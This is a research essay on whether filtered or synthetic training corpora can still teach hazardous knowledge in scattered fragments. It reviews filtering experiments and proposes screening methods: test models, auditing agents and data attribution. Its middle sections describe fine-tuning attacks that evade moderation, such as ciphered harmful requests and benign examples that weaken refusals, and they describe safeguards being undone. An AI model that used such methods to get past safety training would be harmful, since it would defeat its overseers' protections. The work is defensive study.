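The student also has to combine the quantities it infers. In the Functions task, the models had to apply one inferred function to the result of another, after training on similar combinations of other functions. Accuracy was only 6 percentage points above the baseline. Written reasoning might have helped, but the models had to answer without it.

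Practical know-how is the hardest part to assess. Thousands of accounts of failed firings might teach a student which mistakes ruin a glaze, even if no potter stated the rule. Inference from many observations could add most here, because written reasoning can only join facts the student already has. But *Connecting the Dots* tested simple rules with clean data, and a craft depends on many conditions that a log may not record. For example, an experienced potter judges the thickness of a glaze partly by how it runs off the hand. If nobody has described that well enough for a reader to copy it, a student cannot learn it by joining documents.

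## Has harmless text been shown to restore hazardous knowledge?

Nobody has clearly shown that harmless text can restore hazardous knowledge. The experiments with invented couples and coded cities show that models can sometimes combine scattered facts, but those facts were harmless and the training documents contained little else. Data-filtering studies are closer to the real case. Researchers remove the documents a filter flags from the training data, keep the related harmless science, and test what the model still knows. If the remaining documents could together teach the missing subject, the filtered model should still know some of it.

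These studies test proxy knowledge, safer knowledge from a related field that stands in for the dangerous kind. The filtered models lost much of it, so the remaining text did not fully replace what the filter removed. In a few experiments, harmless or even false material raised scores on the removed subject, but it is hard to tell whether the models had learned anything hazardous.

### A model trained without the flagged biology

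O'Brien and colleagues ran the largest of these tests on language models. They used the biology part of WMDP, a public set of four-choice questions. Experts wrote these questions about topics close to biological weapons but left out anything dangerous.

To build their list of suspicious terms, they had a Llama model with 70 billion parameters pick out scientific keywords from 15,231 papers on these topics and then check each keyword again. The final list had 6,178 terms. Pretraining documents with fewer than two of these terms, 91.58% of the total, passed without further review. On labelled test documents, the list caught 98% of those with proxy knowledge, but roughly half of the documents it flagged had none.

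The classifier behind the list was a version of ModernBERT, a small model built to analyse text, which the researchers trained on 198,184 labelled documents. It applied a very strict threshold, rejecting a document if any part of it scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with more science and worked questions. In the first stage, both the strict and the milder filter used only the list of terms. In the second stage, the milder filter let the classifier save flagged documents from removal.

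A model can score 46% on WMDP without knowing the subject, by always choosing the longest answer. The researchers therefore dropped 405 of the 1,273 questions, which three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, called a cloze test, in which the model never sees the options together. They measured the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and counted the most probable one as its choice. The table also gives scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. Guessing would score 25% in every column.

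| Training data | WMDP, multiple choice | WMDP, cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Milder filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

On the cloze test, the strictly filtered model did no better than guessing. But on the multiple-choice questions, both filtered models kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of that is probably test-taking skill. A model that knows ordinary biology can also rule out options that make no biological sense, which would be a small inference from harmless science. The cloze score is the better guide to danger, because someone who needed the answer for a real purpose would not have four options to choose from.

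Next, the researchers tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of paper they had removed. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this training as models whose only safeguards were added after pretraining. If the filtered models had still contained most of the knowledge in a hidden form, it should have come back quickly.

Further training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology soon undid circuit breaking, one of the later safeguards, but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Circuit breaking scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, but it starts from a model that has already learned the subject. The articles presumably taught that model no weapons biology and only made its existing knowledge usable again.

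To test whether the filtered models could still use the missing text, the researchers had a Claude model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, asking that each be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well with the abstract in the prompt, so the filtered models could still work with facts that filtering had removed. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that a user who has the text can often read it without the model's help.

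### What a score near chance can rule out

The cloze score is good evidence against a large leak in this corpus. More than 90% of the documents remained, including plenty of ordinary biology and any document that used only one of the suspicious terms. If the model could reconstruct the tested facts from that text, it should have scored better than guessing.

A small leak could have gone unnoticed. With 1,076 questions, the strictly filtered model's true score could be as high as 27% from sampling error alone. The unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance, so the text left after filtering could have restored about a sixth of that lead undetected.

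The filter also removed a lot of text that could have supplied fragments. A random sample of its terms includes "bioinformatics", "antimicrobial surfaces" and "inactivated vaccine", which appear in many harmless documents. The developer of a pottery model might likewise discard every document containing two words from a glaze chemist's vocabulary. That would remove the full recipe for Corran blue, and perhaps the article on why bricks crack, but keep the gardening column on wood ash. The experiment therefore tested only the text left after broad filtering, so it provides weaker evidence about a filter that removes only hazardous documents.

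The test also asks about a fixed set of facts, so a student could fail it and still have learned a procedure it doesn't cover. And the models had to answer without written reasoning, which is when models are worst at combining facts from separate documents.

Model size is a further limit, since the information left after filtering may have been too little for a model with 6.9 billion parameters but might be enough for one many times that size. The tested models were weak even for their size, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one passed 50% on the full set of questions. On the 868 harder-to-game questions, the unfiltered model scored 43%, while a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 65%.

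O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise scientific knowledge because only a small share of documents contains it. They contrast this knowledge with tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can show without knowing exact facts and which filtering has suppressed less reliably. If they are right, filtering would work less well for a procedure whose pieces also occur in thousands of everyday documents, which is the kind of procedure that mosaic leakage concerns.

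### Medical passages in ordinary documents

Many documents about one subject contain a few sentences about another. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall an early sign that such sentences can together teach a model the other subject. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English web pages, some of which happened to quote a little French, and researchers could later get basic French out of it.

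Rathi and Radford compared two ways of removing medicine from a corpus while keeping biology. Their document filter dropped whole documents that a classifier judged to be medical. Their token filter targeted only the medical words and phrases within documents, either replacing them with a placeholder or leaving them visible but not training the model to predict them. They used educational web pages and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

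They measured how well each model predicted medical articles, then estimated how much compute a model trained on unfiltered data would need to predict them equally well. For the largest model, document filtering cut this effective compute by a factor of about 30, and token filtering with placeholders cut it by a factor of more than 7,000. Filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one wrongly described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

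Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the neighbouring subject, and had no visible effect on more distant subjects. The researchers also varied the strictness of each filter, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, the token filter consistently lowered biology scores less.

The difference between 30 and 7,000 suggests that the models learned a good deal of medicine from documents the document filter had accepted. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that passages scattered through acceptable documents can together teach a subject. However, the passages were recognisably medical by themselves, so this does not demonstrate mosaic leakage. If each sentence counted as a separate document, the filter would have missed some medical documents.

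The factor of 7,000 may also exaggerate how much knowledge was involved. A model that has hardly ever seen medical words will predict medical articles badly, however much it has learned about the body. The two filters' results were closer on the exam questions, although the token filter still removed more knowledge.

Token filtering would appeal to a developer worried about fragments mainly because it discards less harmless text. To remove a few settings for Corran blue, the developer could blank out "7 seconds" in the profile of the retired potter and keep the rest of the article, instead of discarding most writing about pottery.

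But the developer would still need to identify those two words. Rathi and Radford trained their classifier to recognise medical language from the surrounding text in the same document, so a similar classifier for pottery would not have access to the other seven settings. The researchers acknowledge a related weakness. Their classifier looks for text about the unwanted subject, but some text may improve a model's ability in that subject without being recognisably about it.

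Their tests with faulty labels suggest that even a few leftover medical words can matter. They flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, so that the filter kept some medical words and removed some harmless ones. A small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. They could compensate by filtering more aggressively and training a larger model, but aggressive filtering made models worse at everything else.

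### Training against what the filter removed

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) start from the concern that a filtered corpus can still teach the unwanted subject. They also used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They ranked educational web pages by medical content and removed the highest-ranked pages, which made up 20% of all tokens. They then trained models with 113 million to about 1 billion parameters on the rest.

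After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that trained the model to be worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. To see how long the effect lasted, they trained each finished model on medical research articles until it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model did. The table gives results for the largest models. The last column shows how much worse each model was than an unfiltered model at giving the right answers to biology questions before this extra training.

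| Method | Medical tokens needed to catch up | Added loss on biology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 0.44 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 1.01 |
| Document filtering and suppression | 2.09 million | 0.59 |

Catching up took about 20 times as many tokens with suppression as with filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of what the model had trained on.

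The figure for document filtering alone is more relevant to mosaic leakage. A hundred thousand tokens is about 200 documents of 500 tokens each, which cannot contain much medical knowledge. The model more likely learned how medical articles are written, or became better at using medical knowledge it had already learned from the remaining 80% of the corpus. If the second explanation is right, the remaining text had taught the model something that the first measurement did not detect. Measuring how well a model predicts articles cannot distinguish these explanations, because prediction improves with style as well as with facts. When O'Brien and colleagues tested factual knowledge, their filtered models resisted training on hundreds of millions of tokens, though the subject, models and measure were all different.

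Comparing models with and without suppression would not measure how much medicine the filtered corpus taught, because pushing a model away from medical text can leave it worse at medicine than if it had never read any.

### Viral proteins and their harmless relatives

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on models trained on proteins instead of prose. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden letters in the string. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their strictest filter also removed proteins from other organisms whose sequences closely resembled viral ones.

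One of their tests measures how well a model predicts the effects of mutations on a protein. The score is the correlation between the model's ranking of the mutations and laboratory measurements, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Without viral proteins in its training data, the largest model scored 0.124 lower on viral proteins and about the same on others. Most of the drop came from one family, the retroviruses.

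Between the smallest and the largest model, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 with unfiltered data and by 0.071 with filtered data. The filter therefore made more difference in larger models, as Rathi and Radford also found for medicine. The filtered models had never trained on a viral protein, but they still improved with size because the larger ones learned more from the non-viral data. Maiwald and colleagues estimated that the filtered models improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones, with a wide margin of error (13% to 60%).

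Filtering can thus look increasingly effective compared with no filtering, even as the filtered model becomes more capable in the removed subject. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might reverse in much larger models, which could learn from the few samples a filter misses. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

Maiwald and colleagues also tested directly whether permitted data could restore the lost ability. They took the largest model with the strictest filter and trained it further on laboratory measurements of mutations, all from non-viral proteins. Its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model. On 16 other sets of viral measurements, from proteins that did not resemble any in the new training data, the extra training closed 33% of the gap.

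However, the 63% figure comes from comparing a model that had the extra training with one that did not. When the unfiltered model got the same training, it also improved and finished 0.091 ahead. The reported figures imply that the gap was about 0.116 at the start, so when both models had the training, it closed only about a fifth of the gap. Much of the gain probably came from learning the task itself, which helps with any protein.

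Other results from the same study suggest that models do not easily learn about particular viruses from other data. When the researchers removed only some viral families from the training data, the models got worse mainly at predicting the sequences of those families, and proteins from the remaining viruses did not make up for the loss. Training on the removed sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance with less than $80 of computing.

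These models differ greatly from a student trained on textbooks, because protein sequences do not state facts or steps. The researchers also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

### New knowledge or better use of old?

Kaunismaa and colleagues (2026) report that training open models on a safeguarded model's harmless answers in a related field recovered about 40% of a measured gap in hazardous capability. This finding resembles mosaic leakage more closely than the others do, because one model learned from harmless text that another model wrote. Whether it is mosaic leakage depends on what the open models gained.

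Suppose a student model can give three of the eight settings for Corran blue, and after training on thousands of harmless pages about pottery it can give six. The pages may have contained the three extra settings, or they may have taught the student enough about kilns in general to estimate a sensible cooling rate for any glaze. The student may also have learned all six settings from the web long before, in which case the pages only trained it to answer potters' questions fully and in the right units. The corpus leaked the recipe only if the student got the missing settings from the pages.

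O'Brien and colleagues had a Claude model rewrite biology papers so that the advanced content was false, then mixed the results into the training data, hoping to lower the filtered models' test scores further. The scores often rose instead. The false papers could not have taught the models correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary made the models more attuned to the subject and better at exploiting patterns in the test.

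The same thing could happen with harmless answers in a related field. Most open models have trained on large amounts of web text, including a lot of science, so they have plenty of half-usable knowledge for further training to bring out. Some of the 40% may well come from this. General skill is also a plausible source, since training on permitted data in the protein study improved both the filtered and unfiltered models. We can't tell from the 40% figure alone how much each explanation contributed.

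The student becomes more dangerous in every case, but the explanations call for different remedies. Removing fragments from the corpus helps only if the student learned the procedure from those fragments. If the student became better at using what it already knew, the developer should look at its earlier training data. If it improved at chemistry in general, the developer would have to give up some of the ordinary chemistry that the corpus was meant to teach.

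The boundary between general skill and specific knowledge is not always sharp. A rule such as "thick glazes need slow cooling" is general skill, but it might also be the missing piece for one particular glaze. Experimenters can still separate the clear cases by changing the facts. They could write a second version of the pottery pages in which every setting for Corran blue is wrong. A student that learns the settings from the pages would repeat the wrong values, while one that only got better at using old knowledge would keep giving the right ones. Experimenters could also leave out a single fragment. If the student can't give the percentage of ash when the gardening column is missing, and nothing else changes, it almost certainly learned the percentage from that column.

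### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have run a full test of this. Such a test would start with a corpus written by a teacher model, in which experts agree that every document is harmless. Before training, the student would have to be unable to give the procedure, even with its refusals removed. After training, the experimenters would ask for the whole procedure, not just separate facts, and compare the student with another trained on the same corpus without the fragments of the procedure.

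Each existing study lacks several of these parts. The language-model filtering studies used mostly ordinary web text and measured what a model still knew after a large cut to its training data, without tracing any answer to particular harmless documents. They also tested facts or text prediction, which provide little evidence about whether a student could put eight steps in order. None compared filtered and unfiltered language models with more than 6.9 billion parameters.

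A team could run such an experiment without dangerous material by inventing a glaze, scattering its settings through a synthetic corpus at different rates, and training students of several sizes. The results would show whether the whole chain can work, and at what student size and rate of repetition it starts to work. They would not show how often an ordinary pipeline accidentally writes all the pieces of a real hazard.

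## Can a corpus be screened by training a model on it?

Before training the real student model, a developer can train a small model on the synthetic corpus and test what it has learned. This tests the documents' combined effect, because the small model has trained on all of them. It can detect a corpus that teaches a large part of a hazardous subject. It will usually miss a single procedure unless the developer already knows which questions to ask, and a small model may fail to learn or combine fragments that a larger student would.

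### The procedure

A test model is a model trained on a corpus only to find out what the corpus teaches. Researchers have used all the steps below for other purposes, and a developer could combine them to look for mosaic leakage:

1. Choose a base model that lacks the hazardous knowledge, and remove its refusals so that nobody mistakes a refusal for ignorance. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained are possible candidates.
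2. Prepare a control corpus that matches the real one in length, style, teacher and general subject but lacks the suspected fragments. For Corran blue, this could be the same teacher's books on pottery without any text about that glaze.
3. Train one copy of the base model on each corpus with the same settings.
4. Ask both copies the same proxy questions, first with immediate answers and then with written reasoning.
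5. Compare the two copies' scores.

The control matters because a model trained on thousands of pages about pottery may do better on any question about kilns. A developer who isn't looking for a particular procedure doesn't know which fragments to remove, so the control can match the corpus only in style and length. Part of any gap between the two models' scores will then come from ordinary science that the corpus was meant to teach.

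A gap that appears only with written reasoning is still a warning, because a user can let the real student reason in writing.

### How large a gap the test can detect

Suppose the test has 500 four-choice questions and both copies score near 25%, as they would by guessing. The standard error of one score, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 500), or 1.9 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √2 times as large, or about 2.7 points.

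A difference conventionally counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the measured difference to exceed that threshold 80% of the time, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger, for a total of 2.8 standard errors, or about 8 points.

A model that knows a share *x* of the answers and guesses the rest scores 25% plus 75% of *x*, so to gain eight points it would have to learn the answers to about 53 of the 500 questions. If the corpus taught the whole recipe for Corran blue, and the test had one question about each of the eight settings, the expected score would rise by only 1.2 points. The test would detect that gain about 7% of the time, compared with a 5% false alarm rate if the corpus taught nothing.

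The developer can reduce the noise by comparing the two copies question by question. Copies of one base model often guess the same option, and those questions cancel out. Only questions that exactly one copy answers correctly add noise. If they make up a share *d* of the test, the standard error is about √(*d* / 500). Two independent guessers would differ in this way on 37.5% of the questions, which gives the same 2.7 points as before. If the copies differ on only 10%, the standard error falls to 1.4 points, and a gap of 4 points is enough.

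Extra training runs reduce a different source of error. Two runs on the same corpus may differ because the order of the documents and the random starting values can change what a model learns. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models for each condition, using four random starting points and three document orders. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, in addition to the error from the questions, the required gap is about 14 points with one run per corpus. With four runs per corpus, the required gap is at most 10 points, and probably less, because lucky guesses also tend to average out.

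A developer who tests twenty hazardous subjects at the usual threshold should expect one false alarm even if the corpus is harmless. A stricter threshold prevents this, but it raises the gap needed to flag a subject from about 8 points to almost 11.

### Testing for a whole procedure

Multiple-choice scores are weak evidence that a test model has learned a whole procedure, even when the gap is large. The model might pick 1,265 °C from four options but be unable to produce the number itself. It might also get all eight settings right and still put the steps in the wrong order. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) makes the broader point that a benchmark score samples one facet of a capability and does not define it.

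A developer who knows the procedure can ask the trained model for it. A guesser would get all eight glaze settings right only once in a hundred million attempts. One correct recipe in a hundred attempts would therefore be overwhelming evidence that the corpus teaches the procedure, provided the control model never gives it. The developer should also count partly correct recipes, because a patient potter needs only five of the settings.

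This test is far more sensitive than 500 broad questions, but somebody must write down the hazardous procedure to grade the answers, and that document is itself dangerous. The test also covers only procedures that somebody has thought of.

### When text classifiers find nothing

A study of false facts gives some support to training a model instead of only reading the documents, though it concerns the model's behavior rather than its hazardous knowledge. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on answers that each assumed one false fact, such as that Britain voted in 2016 to stay in the European Union.

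They produced the answers for each fact in two ways. In one, they told the model writing the answers to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. In the other, they described to the model a world in which the falsehood was true. They then deleted these instructions, so the training data contained only everyday questions and wrong answers. The control corpora contained the same questions with truthful answers.

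Models trained on the false answers became misaligned, here meaning that they gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. The instructed version led to more such answers than the other on 11 of 12 facts. Models trained on the truthful controls gave them at the normal rate.

For seven of the facts, the researchers also checked 400 answers from each corpus with two text classifiers, Llama Guard 4 (a safety classifier) and GPT-4o (instructed to score harm).

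| Corpus | Flagged by Llama Guard | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| False facts (highest of any corpus) | 2.25% | 1.25% |
| Bad medical advice | 75.8% | 95.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| Good medical advice | 18.3% | 0% |
| Prudent financial advice | 48.8% | 0% |

Most of the false-fact corpora had no flagged answers. Llama Guard's false alarms on good advice suggest that it partly detects the topic rather than the harm. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) similarly criticises moderation classifiers for flagging unsafe style without accounting for how a document affects a model trained on it.

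None of this is mosaic leakage, since the models did not learn a dangerous procedure. For the two facts where the researchers tested general knowledge, the models scored within about a point of the original. But the classifiers were largely right about the individual answers, and the harm became visible only when the researchers trained a model and compared it with a matched control. A test model could reveal leaked knowledge in the same way, if the developer asks it about that knowledge.

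### Screening without training

Training costs money, so researchers have looked for cheaper warning signs inside the base model. In 2025, Chen and others proposed a method based on persona vectors. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as dishonesty. The developer runs the training text through the base model and measures how far the model's activity moves in that direction.

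*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) found that such measurements worked well when the training text resembled the questions used to test the model, but became unreliable when the two differed. The simplest version sometimes failed completely on a set of wrong mathematics solutions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that persona vectors reacted to the falsehoods in both versions of their data but did not show which version would do more damage. Three traits, including dishonesty, were higher in the more damaging version for all seven facts, but only sycophancy showed a statistically clear difference every time. That may reflect the instruction to assert the claim without qualification.

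The method also requires the developer to choose a trait in advance. A base model may well have a direction for dishonesty, but it is hard to see how it could have one for a glaze recipe it has never learned.

### Auditors that read the data and question the model

A fixed list of questions misses any procedure not on it, but an auditing agent can write new questions after reading the corpus. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave a Claude model access to the training data and to the model from before and after training. The agent could read examples, request summaries of the whole dataset, question both versions of the model and run a harm benchmark. It then scored the training job's risk from 0 to 10.

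The researchers tested it on eight attacks and five harmless datasets, with twenty audits of each. The attacks used training examples that each passed content moderation individually. For example, some taught the model a cipher for harmful requests, and one hid a small share of bad examples in a large harmless set.

| What the agent could use | Attacks detected at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
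| Questions to the two models only | 1.4% |
| The harm benchmark only | 19.4% |
| The training data only | 23.1% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

The agent did best when it could form a suspicion from the data and then test it on the model. It found the hidden bad examples by using summaries of the whole dataset, but tended to miss them when it read a few examples at a time. In another test, a second agent reviewed ten audits and investigated further. Given only the data and the models, this arrangement detected 49.4% of attacks without any false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent.

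The false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from only 100 audits, twenty for each of five harmless datasets, so a rate of 1% means one false alarm. Some of the high scores for harmless datasets also had an explanation, for instance that a model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests.

Even an actual false-alarm rate of 1% could make most alarms false if leaks are rare. If one corpus in a thousand leaked and the agent still detected 56.2% of leaking corpora, only about one alarm in nineteen would be real.

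These attacks also differ from a mosaic. Most of them weakened a model's refusals, so once the agent had found the cipher or trigger phrase, almost any harmful request would expose the problem. A leaked recipe, by contrast, appears only in answer to the right question. An agent that read summaries might notice that several books mention Corran blue and ask how to make it, but the summaries could easily leave out the 31 hours of drying.

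### Tracing the effect to documents

If the test model does better than the control, the developer will want to know which documents to remove. One approach uses gradients. The gradient of a document records how a small change in each weight would alter the model's error in predicting that document. Let *z* be a training document, *z′* a hazardous answer, ℓ the prediction error and *η* the size of a training step. After one step of training on *z*, the error on *z′* falls by approximately:

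*η* ⟨∇ℓ(*z*), ∇ℓ(*z′*)⟩

The angle brackets stand for multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. A large positive value means training on the document makes the hazardous answer more likely. Influence functions refine this estimate by accounting for the curvature of the error, which affects how the weights would settle after retraining. Another approach, which takes less compute, compares the model's internal activity on the document with its activity on the hazardous answer.

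He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used both approaches to find harmless training examples that weaken refusals. They searched two instruction datasets for the examples most similar to ten harmful ones and trained a Llama 2 chat model on the top 100. When the examples came from one of the datasets and were chosen by similarity of internal activity, the model gave harmful answers to 71% of dangerous requests. The rate was 13% after training on 100 random examples and 65.8% after training on 100 openly harmful ones.

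The chosen examples were often lists or mathematics problems. These could not have taught the model how to do anything dangerous, so they probably made it more likely to use what it had already learned. The gradient ranking worked properly only when the researchers measured distance from safe answers as well as similarity to harmful ones. When they compared examples only with harmful answers, the 100 lowest-ranked examples did more damage than the 100 highest-ranked in both datasets, and far more in one.

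Later work has tested such rankings on larger datasets by removing documents and retraining. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied OLMo 2, an open model that sometimes complied with a harmful request when the user added a harmless formatting instruction. The study ranked all 378,341 pairs of answers from one stage of the model's training. Removing the top 30,000 pairs cut the rate of harmful answers from 7.6% to 2.9%, while removing 30,000 at random cut it only to 6.7%. The ranking cost $30 using the model's internal activity, $320 using gradients and $500 using a language model to judge the text. However, many of the top-ranked pairs rewarded a harmful answer over a refusal, so a careful reader could have found them by reading each one on its own.

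Fragments are harder to trace because their effects depend on each other. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their scores cannot reveal interactions between types of examples. In the Corran blue example, each of the 84 documents gives two or three settings, and each setting appears 28 times. Removing any one document would barely change what the student learns, so even a perfect measure of that effect would give every document a score close to zero, although the 84 together teach the whole recipe. The developer would have to remove all the documents that give one setting, retrain the test model and check whether it still learns the recipe.

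Gradient methods are also poor at finding documents that state a particular fact. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites a study by Ruis and others of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which the supporting documents were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. It also cites work by Chang and others in which keyword search outperformed a gradient method. The most influential documents may instead help the model with related names and types of fact. When a test model gives a specific hazardous answer, searching the corpus for the facts in that answer is probably a better first step than using a gradient method.

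The methods also differ in speed. Kowal and colleagues took 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 examples with influence functions, excluding a computationally intensive preparatory calculation, and 57 seconds with the simplest measure of internal activity. At those rates, a million similar examples would take about 13 days with influence functions and 16 hours with the simplest measure.

### A small test model and a large student

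The main objection to this approach is that a small test model may not learn what a large student will. Larger models can learn rarer facts, and stronger models are better at combining them. If a 1-billion-parameter model scores no better than its control, that is therefore weak evidence that a 70-billion-parameter student would be safe.

Developers can respond by training test models of several sizes. If the gap between them and the control grows with size, that is a warning, even if the largest test model still can't give the recipe. A gap that stays at zero is weaker evidence that the corpus is safe, because accuracy can stay near zero up to a certain model size and then jump, as Gu and colleagues found.

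Evidence on whether results carry over between models is mixed, and it concerns behaviour rather than knowledge. The examples that He and colleagues chose with a 7-billion-parameter model also weakened refusals in a 13-billion-parameter model. Paulo and colleagues found that the bad advice that mattered most often differed between models. When they scored how much each piece of advice mattered, the correlation between two models' scores was usually 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars and sometimes negative for advice about careers or education. The correlation between two runs of the same model was 0.75 to 0.85. A test model might therefore detect a leak correctly but identify the wrong documents as its source.

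Fine-tuning a strong base model addresses the objection more directly, because such a model can already combine facts well. But a strong model has usually trained on much of the web and may have learned the hazardous procedure there, leaving the corpus nothing to add. The developer can limit the test to questions that the model failed beforehand, though it may have failed some of them because it could not yet use what it had learned. Fine-tuning on the corpus alone also leaves out the web text that would otherwise make the fragments harder to learn. The test model may therefore learn fragments that the real student would not, which makes a false alarm more likely and a missed leak less likely.

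Developers can test checkpoints, the copies of the real student saved during training, which removes any doubt about whether a test model's size and mix of text match the student's. They can compare a checkpoint from before the synthetic text with one from after it, but without a matched control, ordinary learning can also raise the score. An early checkpoint may be as limited as a small test model, and by the time the student can join the fragments, most of the money has been spent. Removing the knowledge afterwards is unreliable. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* cites studies in which suppressed behaviour returned after training on independent facts.

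Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The rough costs in the table assume that a rented H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour, the price Xiao and Aranguri use. The corpus has 32 billion tokens, like the Tencent textbooks, and the control is the same size.

| Reply to the objection | Models trained | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
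| Several sizes | 0.5, 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each on the corpus and on the control | $7,700 |
| Strong base model | 70 billion parameters, on the corpus and on the control | $47,000 |
| Checkpoints of the student | None beyond the student itself | Under $100 per checkpoint |

Four runs per corpus would raise the first two figures to about $31,000 and $187,000. Training a 70-billion-parameter student on 10 trillion tokens would cost about $7.3 million on the same assumptions. Even using the strong base model would cost far less than that, and a leak discovered at the student's last checkpoint could waste most of the $7.3 million.

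These figures rise in proportion to the corpus. For 8 trillion synthetic tokens, a single run of the 70-billion-parameter test model would cost about $5.8 million, so the developer would have to train on a sample, which can break up a mosaic. If each setting of the glaze appears in only one document, a random tenth of the corpus has one chance in a hundred million of containing all eight settings. The chance rises to about 65% if each setting appears in 28 separate documents. A random sample is therefore more useful for detecting repeated facts, which a student is likely to learn. Sampling by topic, so that all the pottery books stay together, would preserve more of the fragments than sampling at random.

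A developer can also measure how much a particular test model misses. They could scatter an invented recipe through the test copy of the corpus, with each setting appearing about as often as a real fragment would, and then ask the test model for the recipe. If the model can't give it, its failure to give a hazardous one is very little evidence that the corpus is safe. If it can, a clean result is more reassuring, at least for procedures about as long, as often repeated and as easy to piece together.

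## Can a corpus be searched for pieces that fit together?

A corpus of 100 million documents contains about 5 quadrillion pairs, too many for any language model to judge one by one. To search for fragments, a developer needs some idea of what to look for, such as a subject, a name, a list of elements or a procedure to rebuild. Researchers have built parts of such a search, but nobody appears to have published a test of one on a whole training corpus.

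A corpus of *n* documents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Minder and colleagues had a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters write short comments on 51.4 million web documents, which took about 13,012 GPU-hours, or just under a second per document on one chip. If judging a pair took no longer, a million chips would need about 144 years to judge every pair in a corpus of 100 million documents. The search might still find nothing, because knowing two settings of the Corran blue glaze leaves a million possible combinations of the other six, so no pair would look dangerous.

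Simpler comparisons are much faster. A program can represent each document's subject as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and find the documents whose lists are most alike. But fragments that fit together may have very different subjects. The gardening column on wood ash resembles other gardening columns more than it resembles the article on why bricks crack.

### What database security found

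Designers of secure databases were working on this problem by the 1980s, because they wanted to let people read some entries without enabling them to work out others. Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues separate two versions of the problem in *NCSC Technical Report*, a survey for the US National Computer Security Center. Inference means deducing a protected fact from visible ones. Aggregation means that a collection is more sensitive than any item in it. Mosaic leakage can take either form. For example, eight stated settings are an aggregation, while a kiln temperature that could be estimated from thousands of firing logs is an inference.

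A traditional example of aggregation, which Lunt discussed in 1989, is an intelligence agency's phone book. The book is classified even though each entry is unclassified. Ashby and colleagues point out that the agency should first decide what it wants to protect, which might be its size, its structure or the names of staff with special skills.

Sometimes only the link between two items is secret, such as which client pays for which project. Denning and Lunt proposed storing the link in a separate table with a higher classification, so that more people could read the lists of clients and projects. A corpus has no such tables, but a developer could do something similar by deleting the name "Corran blue" from the fragments. The numbers would remain, but a reader would have trouble telling what they were for. Ashby and colleagues considered this kind of aggregation solved. They found no comparable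 solution for the phone book, where the danger comes from the number of similar entries.

In 1988, Hinke proposed a way to detect inferences. His method represents people, places and things as points and their relationships as links, then looks for a second route between two points. If a classified link connects a company to an agency, and a chain of unclassified links also connects them, a reader may be able to infer the classified link. The method finds simple chains of this kind but misses more complex reasoning.

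Later tools had similar limits. DISSECT listed alternative routes between tables, but a person had to decide whether each route revealed a secret. AERIE searched for routes to a secret, but the user had to name it first.

A developer could apply Hinke's idea to text by following shared names from one document to another. If the school exercise on ratios names a potter, and a profile says that she makes Corran blue, a program can connect the exercise to the glaze. But the number of documents grows quickly with each step. If each document leads to 50 others, two steps reach 2,500 documents and three reach 125,000.

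Ashby and colleagues report that the inference problem cannot be solved in general, because no system can account for everything people know and every way they reason. *Database Security* (2010), a historical survey, adds that more controls against inference make a database less usable.

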